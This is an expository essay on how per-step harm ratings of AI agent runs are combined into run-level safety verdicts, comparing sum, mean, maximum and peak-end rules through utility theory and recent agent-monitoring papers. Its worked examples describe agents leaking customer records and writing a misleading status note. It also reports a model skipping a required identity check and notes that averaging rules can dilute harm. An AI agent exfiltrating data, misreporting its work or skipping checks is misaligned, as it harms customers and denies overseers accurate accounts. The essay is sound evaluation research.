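# Combining step-by-step risk ratings into one judgement of a long AI agent run

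## Step ratings, run scores and the three conditions in dispute

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent behaved safely often give each action a numerical rating for harm or risk. But a developer deciding whether to release the agent needs a verdict on the whole run, so someone has to choose how to combine the ratings.

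Psychologists and economists had earlier faced a similar problem, with pain and pleasure in place of harm. They wanted to work out what a whole episode was worth from a record of how someone felt at each moment. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that under certain conditions one should add up the moments, and they stated those conditions precisely enough to test any other method against them.

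The method of combining step ratings matters little in a run of two tool calls, but agents now work for long enough that it makes a difference. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a test set of 1,000 records of agent work that average about 49 tool calls each. The older test sets it uses for comparison average between 1.5 and 7.

### Runs, steps and their labels

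A run is the full course of an agent's work, from the user's request to the last action. Many papers call it a "trajectory" or "episode". A step is one action by the agent and what it observes in return. *AgentDoG2* writes a run as a sequence (u, t₁, …, tₙ), where u is the user's request and each step tᵢ = (aᵢ, oᵢ) pairs an action aᵢ with an observation oᵢ. If the user asks for more disk space, aᵢ might be a command to delete old files and oᵢ the system's list of deleted files.

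Step labels and run labels in that paper take the same two values, safe and unsafe, but they rest on different evidence. Whoever labels a step sees the request, the earlier steps, the descriptions of the available tools and the action the agent is about to take. They do not see the result, since the point is to catch a bad action before it has one. Whoever labels the run sees everything, results included. The paper then links the two levels by definition:

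run is unsafe ⇔ there is at least one i for which tᵢ is unsafe.

A run in which the agent meets a malicious instruction and refuses it counts as safe. The run's label is tied to the labels of its completed steps, but a label given before an action is carried out can still disagree with the run's label. For example, a delete command may look routine until the returned list shows the wrong files.

Other researchers label the run separately from its steps, and the two levels then disagree more often. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled a run by whether the agent completed its task and each step by whether it helped. On one set of question-answering tasks, 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and on a set of function-calling tasks, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were right. The step labels therefore did not determine the run label. The survey *Towards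 trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reserves run-level measures mainly for release decisions in high-risk domains, where harm typically comes from a finished workflow or a clinical recommendation rather than a single call.

### Who rates the steps

A step rating is a number or label that a rater gives one step to describe its harm or risk. The rater may be a person, a general language model acting as a judge, or a classifier trained for the job.

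Fan and colleagues had two human experts independently mark each of 8,509 steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. Their scale runs the opposite way from a harm scale, with higher scores for better steps. Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to something unrelated. The number of −1s therefore reflects how long errors persisted as well as how many there were. *StepShield* (2026) labels 9,429 runs by coding agents in less detail, marking the step where the violation begins in each run that goes wrong.

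Language-model judges can rate individual steps or the whole run. In *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026), a model writes several criteria for the task, then scores every step on each criterion from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), each judge reads the record of the run and returns a single risk score from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counts as unsafe. This score is a global judgement, which means a verdict reached by considering the whole run rather than computed from step ratings.

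Trained classifiers mostly serve as guards that check an action before it happens. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained one that grades each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. Of the 731 steps in one of their test sets, 210 are unsafe and 315 controversial, so a yes-or-no rating would count either 210 or 525 steps as unsafe, depending on how it treats the controversial ones. The guard in *DreamGuard* (2026) produces two numbers at each step, one for the danger of the proposed action itself and one for the risk that has built up over the run so far, because an action can look harmless alone and still contribute to a harmful outcome.

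*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) keeps two quantities for every step, both between 0 and 1. The raw score is available while the agent is working and measures how untrustworthy the step looks. The audited label comes later, from a human check, a known correct answer or an automatic validator, and records whether the step failed. Adding up the raw scores from any of these raters therefore measures how untrustworthy the steps looked, not how many failed.

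### From ratings to a run score

An aggregation rule is a function that turns the sequence of step ratings into one score or verdict for the run. Let the ratings be x₁, …, xₙ, with 0 for a harmless step and higher numbers for worse ones. Five rules come up again and again:

- the sum, x₁ + … + xₙ;
- the mean, which is the sum divided by n;
- the maximum, which is the rating of the worst step;
- the last step, xₙ;
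- the peak-end average, (maximum + xₙ) / 2.

Several of these rules are already in use, sometimes under other names. *CORA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, defines its "harm rate" as the share of all steps that are both harmful and executed, which is a mean of zeros and ones. *AgentDoG2* defines an unsafe run using a maximum of zeros and ones. Ding offers three options, including the minimum, which picks out the worst step when higher ratings are better. Checking only an agent's final answer amounts to the last-step rule. The peak-end average comes from psychology, where Kahneman and colleagues used it to predict how people rate an unpleasant episode afterwards.

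Two short series of ratings, 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4, show how far the rules diverge. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) discusses both series, which come from an earlier experiment on how people judge lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10. Here they are used as harm ratings for two agent runs. In the first run, the agent opens a file it doesn't need (2), copies customer records to a shared folder (5) and emails them outside the company (8). In the second, it does all of that and then writes a misleading status note (4).

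| Rule | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | Effect of the fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | worse by 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.75 | better by 0.25 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | none |
| Last step | 8 | 4 | better by 4 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 6 | better by 2 |

The fourth step repairs nothing. It is simply one more harmful thing, and under three of the five rules it improves the agent's score.

Opoku and Banahene's default rule, for scores between 0 and 1, is to subtract each score from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1. If each score were the chance that its step fails, and steps failed independently, the result would be the chance that at least one step fails. They prove that the result is never below the highest score or above the sum of the scores. With the example's ratings divided by 10, the rule gives 0.92 for the first run (where the highest score is 0.8 and the sum is 1.5)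 and 0.952 for the second.

They also work out what a final-answer check misses. Among the runs a system accepts, the overall failure rate is the rate of visibly bad final answers plus the rate of runs in which something failed earlier but the answer looked fine. Checking only the answer controls the first rate but not the second, which can be arbitrarily high unless early failures happen to affect the final score.

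### The conditions

The dispute over aggregation rules is about three conditions: additivity, monotonicity and non-discrimination. Monotonicity has two versions that are easily confused, and additivity implies a weaker condition, separability, which people also dispute on its own, so there are five conditions in all. Kahneman and colleagues state counterparts of all five for experiences where higher is better; for harm, the signs are reversed. F is the aggregation rule, x and y are stretches of rated steps, and x·y is x followed by y.

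- Additivity: the score of two stretches joined together equals the sum of their separate scores. F(x·y) = F(x) + F(y).
- Monotonicity in ratings: making any one step worse never makes the run's score better. If x and y have the same length and xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i, then F(x) ≤ F(y).
- Monotonicity in extension: adding a further harmful step never makes the run's score better. F(x·r) ≥ F(x) for any single step with rating r > 0.
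- Non-discrimination: equal ratings count equally wherever in the run they occur, so shuffling the steps changes nothing. F(x) = F(x′) whenever x′ is a reordering of x. The 1997 theory calls this time neutrality.
- Separability: which of two stretches is worse does not depend on what comes before or after them. F(x) > F(y) exactly when F(a·x·b) > F(a·y·b), for any surrounding stretches a and b.

An additive rule satisfies non-discrimination, because F(x) + F(y) is the same in either order, and separability, because the scores of a and b cancel from both sides. The reverse does not hold. For example, the mean satisfies non-discrimination but is not additive. In the next table, the number in brackets is the score the rule gives.

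| Rule | Additivity | Monotonicity in ratings | Monotonicity in extension | Non-discrimination | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes: 15 + 4 = 19 | Yes: a worse step raises the total | Yes: a harmful step adds its own rating | Yes: order does not affect a total | Yes: the surroundings add the same to both |
| Mean | No: 5 and 4 join to 4.75, not 9 | Yes: a worse step raises the total and n stays put | No: 5 falls to 4.75 | Yes: order affects neither the total nor n | No: 6 (6) is worse than 5-5 (5), but 0-6 (3) is better than 0-5-5 (3.33) |
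| Maximum | No: 8 and 4 join to 8, not 12 | Yes: a worse step can only raise the peak or leave it | Yes: the peak cannot fall | Yes: the peak is the same in any order | No: 5 is worse than 2, but 8-5 and 8-2 tie (8) |
| Last step | No: 8 and 4 join to 4, not 12 | Yes: a worse step raises the last rating or leaves it | No: 8 falls to 4 | No: 2-5-8 (8), 8-5-2 (2) | No: 8 is worse than 2, but 8-4 and 2-4 tie (4) |
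| Peak-end average | No: 8 and 4 join to 6, not 12 | Yes: neither the peak nor the end can fall | No: 8 falls to 6 | No: 2-5-8 (8), 8-5-2 (5) | No: 5-5 (5) is worse than 8-0 (4), but 5-5-4 (4.5) is better than 8-0-4 (6) |

Separability fails less seriously under the maximum than under the mean or the peak-end average. Under the maximum, context can hide a difference between two stretches but never reverse it. Under the other two, context can reverse which stretch is worse, though under the mean this happens only between stretches of different lengths.

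Every rule in the table satisfies monotonicity in ratings, which compares runs of the same length, so that condition doesn't help in choosing among them. Monotonicity in extension compares a run with a longer one, and the mean and the peak-end average both fail it. If a run of n steps has mean m, adding a step with rating r changes the mean to m + (r − m)/(n + 1), so the score improves whenever the new step is less harmful than the average so far. In the example, the new mean is 5 + (4 − 5)/4 = 4.75. If the new step is no worse than the existing peak, the peak-end average changes by half the difference between the new last rating and the old one, here (4 − 8)/2 = −2. The score therefore improves whenever the new step is milder than the one before it, even if the new step is harmful.

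The two versions differ in how they treat harmless steps. Kahneman and colleagues derive monotonicity in extension from monotonicity in ratings plus the assumption that a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged. The mean breaks that assumption. Ratings of 2-5-8 have a mean of 5, but adding a harmless step rated 0 lowers it to 3.75, so an agent could lower its mean by taking more harmless steps.

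*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), an earlier paper on painful episodes, calls monotonicity in extension "temporal monotonicity" and treats it as the most compelling rule for evaluating episodes. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) also treat it as a logical principle, and point to summation over time as a simple model that obeys it. The maximum obeys it too, but only weakly, because added pain that doesn't exceed the earlier peak leaves the maximum unchanged.

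Non-discrimination can fail less obviously than it does in the last-step rule. The default rule in Ding is a weighted mean whose weights grow through the run, so that the last step counts e^λ times as much as the first, where λ is an adjustable parameter. At λ = 0 a step's position does not affect its weight, but at λ = 1 the last step counts about 2.7 times as much as the first.

### Three positions

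One position is utility integration, which values an extended episode by adding up the values of its moments. Applied to agents, it makes the harm of a run the sum of the harm in its steps. A second position is that a run is as bad as its worst step. A third is that a person or model should judge the run as a whole, and that this verdict need not equal any fixed function of the step ratings.

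## The case for adding the ratings

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined "an ideally perfect instrument" that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The happiness in any period would be the area between the curve and a line marking zero. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham, who gave pleasure two dimensions, intensity and duration. Bentham thought one should subtract the total pain from the total pleasure.

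A run with a harm rating on every step looks much like Edgeworth's curve, with the sum of the ratings corresponding to the area under the curve. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the sum is the right score. Edgeworth proposed the area as the measure, and Kahneman and colleagues worked out the assumptions needed to justify using it.

Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is the person's verdict on the whole episode afterwards. Total utility is what the episode was worth, calculated from the instant utilities by rules that one can state and defend. In an agent's run, these correspond to the step rating, the global judgement and the run score. Total utility is the standard in this scheme, so remembered utility can be mistaken, and Kahneman's experiments on pain suggest that it often is.

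People's choices can also fail to reflect what an episode contained. In an example from the same paper, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient forgets the shock by the next morning and has no preference between the toasters, but breakfast with the faulty one is still worse.

Kahneman and colleagues allow two readings of total utility. It can be a standard of correctness for something people already do, as grammar is for speech, or it can be the quantity that a benevolent planner would try to maximise. The planner reading applies more easily to AI agents, because an operator who is responsible for all the damage its agents do has an obvious reason to care about the total.

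### Four axioms, read as claims about harm

The theory rests on four axioms about episodes that one can join end to end.

| Axiom | For experiences | For harm ratings of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral stretches | Adding a neutral stretch leaves total utility unchanged | Adding a harmless step leaves the run exactly as bad as it was |
| 2. Monotonicity in instant utility | Raising instant utility never lowers total utility | Making a step worse never makes the run better |
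| 3. Monotonicity in total utility | Replacing part of an episode with something better in total improves the episode | Replacing part of a run with a worse stretch makes the run worse |
| 4. Cardinality | Raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two episodes never changes which is better | Raising equally many ratings by the same amount in two runs never changes which is worse |

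Axiom 2 is monotonicity in ratings, which every rule in the previous section satisfies. The other three need more care.

Axiom 1 makes sense only if the scale has a true zero. Kahneman and colleagues think pleasure and pain have one, just as temperature has a point that feels neither hot nor cold. If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one pail warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neutral. Nobody feels the zero of a harm scale, so an evaluator has to define it. Skyrms and Narens describe a way to find zero without relying on feeling. An episode of no length has no value, so an episode at the neutral level is worth the same as no episode, however long it lasts. For agents, a step deserves a rating of 0 if the run is no worse with the step than without it.

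Many rating scales have no zero. If a judge gives harmless steps a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, forty harmless steps add up to 40, the same as eight steps with the worst rating. Subtracting 1 from every rating fixes this, but only if a 1 means no harm rather than very little harm.

The evaluator also has to decide whether ratings can be negative, so that good steps cancel bad ones the way Bentham let pleasures cancel pains. If helpful steps get negative harm ratings, enough useful work can offset a leak and bring the agent's total close to zero. A scale that starts at 0 prevents this, but it also gives no credit for repairs, such as restoring files the agent deleted.

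Axiom 1 also supports the sum but not the mean, since adding a harmless step to a run leaves the sum unchanged but can change the mean. This difference is easy to miss because Kahneman, in *Objective happiness*, says to evaluate an episode by the integral of instant utility but defines a person's objective happiness as the average over a period. The two give the same ranking for periods of equal length, but they can rank agent runs differently because runs vary in length.

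Kahneman and colleagues call Axiom 3, which gives separability, the crucial one. They acknowledge that separability would clearly be false if stated for events. For example, whether a strenuous walk in the afternoon is better than reading a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They answer that the measure of instant utility must already include such effects. The tired tennis player reports enjoying the walk less, and the axiom applies to those reports.

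Kahneman and Riis defend the same distinction in *Living, and thinking about it* with the example of a rich lunch and a tennis game. The order of the two events matters because tennis is much less enjoyable right after lunch. They argue that once the reports reflect this effect, the order of the reports does not matter.

The equivalent for an agent is a rating that takes the earlier steps into account. Sending a compressed folder is harmless if the agent filled it with public documents and serious if it filled it with customer records. A rater who has seen the earlier steps can give the same action a 0 in the first case and an 8 in the second. Axiom 3 then concerns only the ratings. The theory does address how steps affect each other, though critics doubt that a rating can capture everything that passes between them.

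Axiom 3 also separates the sum from the maximum. The maximum satisfies Axioms 1 and 2 on a scale that starts at 0, but it fails Axiom 3 because 8-5 and 8-2 have the same maximum. Anyone who judges a run by its worst step must therefore deny that replacing a stretch with a worse one always makes the run worse. The mean, the last-step rule and the peak-end average fail Axiom 1, because adding a harmless step at the end can lower all three.

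### From the axioms to a sum

Theorem 1 in Kahneman and colleagues uses Axioms 1 to 3. In their version, total utility ranks episodes by the integral over time of a transformed instant utility. For steps, the integral becomes a sum. The three axioms hold exactly when there is a function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that

run x is at least as bad as run y ⇔ v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ) ≥ v(y₁) + … + v(yₘ).

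The function v converts a rating into the weight it carries in the total. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator can rank any two runs consistently, and that very small changes in the ratings never make the ranking change abruptly.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses such a conversion in its method for choosing which tools an agent may use. The method turns the risk grades low, medium and high into penalties of 0, 1 and 4. The gap between medium and high is wide so that the risk of an irreversible action, such as deleting or paying, outweighs the convenience of a shorter path. The paper treats the exact value of 4 as unimportant as long as the gap is wide. But the value does matter when penalties are added over a long run, because five medium-risk steps are worse than one high-risk step if the high-risk penalty is 4, but not if it is 10.

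Theorem 1 doesn't specify v, and the choice of v sometimes changes which run is judged worse. For example, one run might be rated 8-0-0 and another 3-3-3. If v leaves the ratings as they are, the totals are 8 and 9, so the run with three mild steps is worse. If v squares them, the totals are 64 and 27, so the run with one severe step is worse.

In other cases every v gives the same answer. Kahneman and Riis point out that one can usually compare two periods by how much time each contains at or below each level of utility, without fixing the exact scale. The equivalent for harm is to count the steps at or above each rating. The run 2-5-8-4 has at least as many steps as 2-5-8 at or above every rating, so no permitted v can make it the better run. The comparison fails only when the counts cross, meaning that each run has the higher count at some rating, as with 8-0-0 and 3-3-3. Kahneman and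 Riis expect crossings to be rare in data on people's experience. They may be common among agent runs, where evaluators often have to weigh many small harms against one large one.

A steep v brings the sum close to the worst-step rule, but enough mild steps will still outweigh any single step, as long as mild steps have any weight. Suppose v cubes the ratings. A step rated 8 then has a weight of 512 and a step rated 2 has a weight of 8, so 65 steps rated 2 add up to more than one step rated 8.

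Theorem 1 also covers some rules that aren't written as sums. Opoku and Banahene's default rule is based on a product, which logarithms turn into a sum, so it ranks runs exactly as a sum with v(x) = −ln(1 − x) does, provided every score is below 1. An evaluator who uses this rule has therefore accepted Axioms 1 to 3, even if only implicitly.

Theorem 2 leaves no choice of v. If Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold, total utility ranks episodes by the integral of instant utility itself, so an agent's runs rank by the plain sum of their ratings. The theorem doesn't assume Axiom 3 separately because Axioms 1 and 4 together imply the part of it that the proof needs.

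Axiom 4 is a strong assumption about the ratings. If two identical runs are each rated 3-0, and we raise the second step of one by 2 and the first step of the other by 2, the runs become 3-2 and 5-0. Under the axiom, these are equally bad. By the same reasoning, if opening an unneeded file rates a 2 and emailing customer records outside the company rates an 8, then opening four unneeded files is exactly as bad as sending the email. Few people who assign ratings from 0 to 10 have agreed that their ratings can be traded off this way. An evaluator needs Theorem 2 to justify adding raw ratings, but only Theorem 1 to justify adding converted ones.

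Both theorems are about rankings, so they don't establish whether a total of 10 is twice as bad as a total of 5. To settle this, Kahneman and colleagues add additivity as an axiom, which makes the score the integral itself rather than just something that ranks episodes in the same order.

Adding ratings over steps instead of moments can also make the total depend on how the work is divided. An hour at one level of pain equals two half-hours at that level, so the integral is the same however the time is divided. But an agent can delete a hundred files with one command or with a hundred, and if every deletion command gets a 5, the totals are 5 and 500. The totals match only if each rating measures how much harm the step did, so that the single large command gets a rating a hundred times higher than each small one.

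### Why the proof works

Suppose each run has at most n steps, where n is at least 3. By Axiom 1, adding harmless steps to a run leaves it exactly as bad as before, so we can extend every shorter run to n steps and compare only runs of the same length.

Axiom 3 now does most of the work. It makes the ranking of alternatives for one part of the run independent of the ratings in the rest. The economist W. M. Gorman had shown in 1968 that a continuous ranking with this property comes from a sum of the form

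V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ),

with one function for each position in the run. At this point a late step could still count for more than an early one, because Vₙ might be larger than V₁. Axiom 1 rules that out. Put a rating x in the first position and 0 everywhere else, and the run is as bad as the single step x. Put x in the last position and 0 everywhere else, and the run is again as bad as the single step x. So V₁(x) = Vₙ(x), and the same holds for every other position. Call the shared function v. By Axiom 2 it never decreases.

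Kahneman and colleagues first make the argument for equal intervals of time, then shrink the intervals and use continuity to reach the integral. For Theorem 2, they add the general form of the step with 3-2 and 5-0: v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e) for any x and e. A function that never decreases and satisfies this equation must be a straight line through zero, so converting the ratings only changes their unit.

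It follows that only the amount of time at each level of utility matters, not its order. The total for a run can therefore be calculated from the number of steps that received each rating. Kahneman and colleagues assume at the outset that the date of an experience is irrelevant, but they need no separate axiom against weighting the beginning or end of an episode. An evaluator who wants late steps to count for more, as in Ding's default rule, has to give up Axiom 1 or Axiom 3. To support the claim that order doesn't matter, Kahneman and Riis describe a 60-year-old woman who was much happier in her thirties than in her forties, or the reverse. If we know nothing else about her, they see no reason to rate her life differently based on which decade was happier.

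The other corollary, monotonicity in extension, follows from Axioms 1 and 2 alone. The maximum also satisfies both axioms, so this corollary gives no reason to prefer the sum.

None of this shows that the total is what anyone should care about. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility a relevant criterion, which they say excludes some human outcomes. Kahneman later conceded more in his chapter with Riis, where he no longer treated overall evaluations as merely flawed measures of experience, because people care about the story of their lives and base decisions on it.

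Adding the ratings for an agent's run assumes that the evaluation is meant to measure the total harm across its steps. That is reasonable if the operator has to repair or pay for each piece of damage. It is much less reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent will ever break a particular rule, or what one action reveals about its goals, because a run with a small total can still include a broken rule or an action that suggests bad goals.

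### Expected harm

Another argument for adding starts from probability. Suppose a step's rating is the chance that the step goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does, as in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). CASEL is a control layer between an agent and its tools. It decides whether to run each proposed tool call directly, verify it first, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage) or ask a human.

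Let pₜ be the probability that step t is wrong, and cₜ the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk of the step is rₜ = pₜcₜ. Let Fₜ be 1 if the step fails and 0 if it doesn't, so that the harm in the whole run is the sum of the terms cₜFₜ. Then

E[c₁F₁ + … + cₙFₙ] = p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ,

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. Mathematicians call this linearity of expectation.

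Suppose an agent reads some customer records, updates them and then writes to the customers. The consequences of an error in these steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, and before the run starts each step has a 10% chance of going wrong. Multiplying each consequence by that chance gives step risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, which add up to 0.15. The next table shows what happens if the errors tend to occur together, are independent, or never occur together.

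| How the errors are related | Chance of at least one error | Chance that all three go wrong | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error always brings the other two | 10% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Independent | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| Never two in the same run | 30% | 0% | 0.15 |

The expected total is the same in every row of the table. This is an advantage over Opoku and Banahene's rule, which gives the chance of at least one failure only when the steps are independent. Agents' errors usually aren't independent, since a wrong belief early in a run can spoil everything after it. But the expected total doesn't show which row applies, and that would matter a great deal to an operator who could survive one error but not three.

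Zhang and colleagues define pₜ so that it depends on what has happened so far in the run. If the agent has just misread the records, a wrong update becomes more likely, and the sum of the step risks is higher than in a run where the agent read them correctly. The average of this sum over runs still equals the expected harm.

The same formula lets an operator keep a running total of the risk. The optional ledger in *CASEL* adds up the estimated risks of the steps the agent has executed directly and blocks direct execution of any step that would take the total over a budget. With a budget of 0.08, the agent in the example reads the records (total 0.02) and updates them (0.07). Writing to the customers would bring the total to 0.15, so that step must be checked first. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected harm from directly executed steps stays within the budget if each step's estimated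 risk is at least as high as its true expected harm.

In their simulation, that condition failed on 54% of the directly executed steps, and harm from those steps was 2% above the budget of 0.08. They simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds and kept the amount of computing equal with and without the ledger. Adding the ledger raised the share of runs with a harmful side effect from 7.02% to 11.82%, and mean total harm from 0.123 to 0.167. Once the ledger is nearly full, the system uses its checks on late steps that carry little risk. In the example, the total stays at 0.07 after the customer letters have gone to a check, and even a step with a risk of 0.02 can't run directly.

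This is evidence against using a running total to decide where to use checks. It has little bearing on adding ratings to score a finished run, and Zhang and colleagues use a sum for that themselves. They also report the share of runs with at least one failed action whose consequence was 0.45 or more, which is closer to a worst-step rule. A different system comes out best on each measure, so which one an operator should install depends on the aggregation rule. One simple system gave its strongest checks to the steps with the highest estimated consequence, and another to the steps with the highest probability times consequence. The first had fewer runs with a serious failure (4.38% against 5.82%) but more total harm per run (0.136 against 0.120).

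If the harm in a run is the sum of the harms from its failed steps, then by linearity of expectation the expected harm is the sum of the step risks. Linearity doesn't prove that harms add up this way, and the simulation can't test it, because it calculates total harm as a sum. The assumption fails if, for example, an agent leaks the same password twice. Each leak might have a consequence of 0.6, but the second does little further damage, so a total of 1.2 overstates the harm.

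An operator who worries about the first row of the table can still add the ratings but look at how bad the total could get instead of its average. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that adds up safety costs over a run and estimates, for each proposed step, how bad the unlucky outcomes could be. If that estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step, returns to the previous state and tries another action.

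### Starting from preferences between whole runs

The discussion so far has started with step ratings and derived a run score from them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying to collect as much reward as possible, and the standard method gives each step a reward and adds the rewards up. Researchers in that field have started instead with someone's preferences between whole runs and asked what those preferences must be like for such step rewards to exist.

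Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start with a person who compares runs and gambles between runs, such as a coin flip between a clean run and a harmful one. They assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms: the person can rank any two gambles, the ranking has no cycles, a small enough change in probabilities never reverses a strict preference, and mixing the same third option into two gambles in equal proportion doesn't change which is better. It follows that each run can be given a number u such that the person ranks gambles by their average u. When runs are judged for harm, u is how bad the run is. At this stage u is defined only for whole runs, not for individual steps.

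The fifth axiom is memorylessness. When someone compares two continuations from the same state, what the agent did to reach that state makes no difference to which is worse. One might expect this to produce a sum, but it produces something more general:

u(step, then rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(rest).

A memoryless evaluator can give each step a value r and a positive multiplier m that scales everything after it. Suppose an agent gives itself administrator rights, and the evaluator rates the harm of this step at 2 and thinks it doubles the badness of whatever follows. If the remaining steps have harms of 3 and 1, the run scores 2 + 2 × (3 + 1) = 10, whereas a plain sum would give 6.

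Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity, to get the plain sum. They also give a simpler form of it that, combined with memorylessness, leads to the same result. Suppose two ways of beginning a run, with harms of 5 and 0, lead to the same state, and two ways of continuing from there have harms of 8 and 0. One coin flip gives either both harms (5 then 8) or neither. Another gives exactly one of them (5 then 0, or 0 then 8). The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two coin flips. Under a sum, both have an average harm of 6.5.

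This is the assumption behind the identical last column in the table of errors. Someone who thinks that two harms in one run are worse than the same two harms in separate runs will prefer the second coin flip, and no set of fixed step values will add up to the right answer for that person. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reaches an equivalent condition with a different argument. The condition is that the person doesn't care which of two equally likely runs has to begin with an extra step.

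Unlike the 1997 theory, these results don't require ratings as a starting point. The values of the steps come from the person's comparisons, and the gambles fix how large they are, so nothing like Axiom 4 is necessary. The results also show how much depends on what a step's value may take into account. Bowling and colleagues note that if the value may depend on the entire history, one can always define it as the change in u when the step is added, which makes any score a sum. This works even for the maximum, which in the run 2-5-8-4 rises by 2, 3, 3 and 0, adding up to 8. That somewhat weakens Kahneman's answer about lunch and tennis, because saying that the ratings add means less when each rating takes in more of the run's history.

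Some reasonable goals break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one total while keeping another above a floor can violate both the axiom about mixing in a third option and the axiom about small changes in probability. One such goal is to finish as many tasks as possible while keeping expected harm below a ceiling. Adding the ratings also requires a single scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting a single scale rules out values that can't be compared or measured in the same unit, so some number of deleted backups must count as being as bad as one breach of privacy.

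## The case for letting the worst step decide

When an evaluator adds up the harm ratings for each step, enough minor lapses will outweigh one serious leak. People who want the worst step to decide reject this because they think some harms disqualify a run, however good or long the rest of it is.

Suppose two customer-service agents take 40 steps each. One makes a trivial slip at every step, each rated 1. The other reads a stranger's card number out to a caller, a mistake rated 10, and makes no other mistakes. The sums are 40 and 10 and the means are 1 and 0.25, so both rules rank the first run as worse. The maximums are 1 and 10, which rank the second run as worse, and most operators would probably agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe a similar pair. Two file-management agents each get 80% of their tasks right, but one fails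 by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting shared documents.

"Disqualify" can mean that good behaviour elsewhere never makes up for a severe harm or, more strongly, that no number of lesser harms ever adds up to a severe one. The mean conflicts with even the weaker claim, because harmless steps lower it. If ratings start at 0, no step can lower the sum, so the sum conflicts only with the stronger claim. Much of the published case for worst-step scoring is an argument against averaging rather than summing.

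### Caps and minimums in practice

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check the record of a run against them. Seven evaluators each score the run from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Critical evaluators have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1. The final score is

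min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

The cap is meant to stop good results on peripheral measures from hiding a catastrophic failure. The next table shows the cap applied to two invented runs, using five of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rules (critical) | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Expected plan (critical) | 3 | 100 | 90 |
| Order of actions (important) | 2 | 100 | 40 |
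| Tool arguments (important) | 2 | 100 | 40 |
| Final state (low) | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| Lowest critical score | | 30 | 90 |
| Final score | | 30 | 72.7 |

Run A has the higher weighted average, but the cap puts its score well below run B's. The cap has no effect on run B because its average is already lower than its lowest critical score. AgentPex can also change the tiers from run to run, promoting the final-state evaluator from low to critical when it detects a failed outcome.

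This cap applies to evaluators, each of which considers the whole run, rather than to steps. For step ratings where higher is worse, the equivalent is a floor under the run's score. If the worst rating reaches a critical level, the run gets that rating, and otherwise it gets the mean. With the critical level at 7, the run 2-5-8-4 scores 8 instead of 4.75, and adding harmless steps can't lower it. But a cap or floor prevents dilution only for harms that someone has classed as critical. The score of a run rated 2-5 still falls from 3.5 to 2.33 when the agent adds a harmless step rated 0.

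That classification can go wrong in the other direction too. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an airline agent correctly cancels two duplicate bookings. AgentPex finds four instances of subjective or overly polite phrasing and gives the run 85 for output rules. That evaluator is classed as critical, so the final score is also 85. The phrasing set this score, even though the agent had also failed to check that the cancellations went through, which looks like the more serious lapse.

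Overlapping rules make this more likely. The agent's instructions forbid it from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. That rule belongs with the order of actions, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the extracting model may also list it under output rules, so that one mistake lowers two scores. Under the cap, the double penalty matters less than the change in severity, because the second listing turns an important failure into a critical one.

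Even if each run's score is capped, averaging across runs can also hide failures. On 424 customer-service runs by three older models, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average final score, 62.9, compared with 57.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But o4-mini was also the only one of the three to skip a required identity check, which it did seven times.

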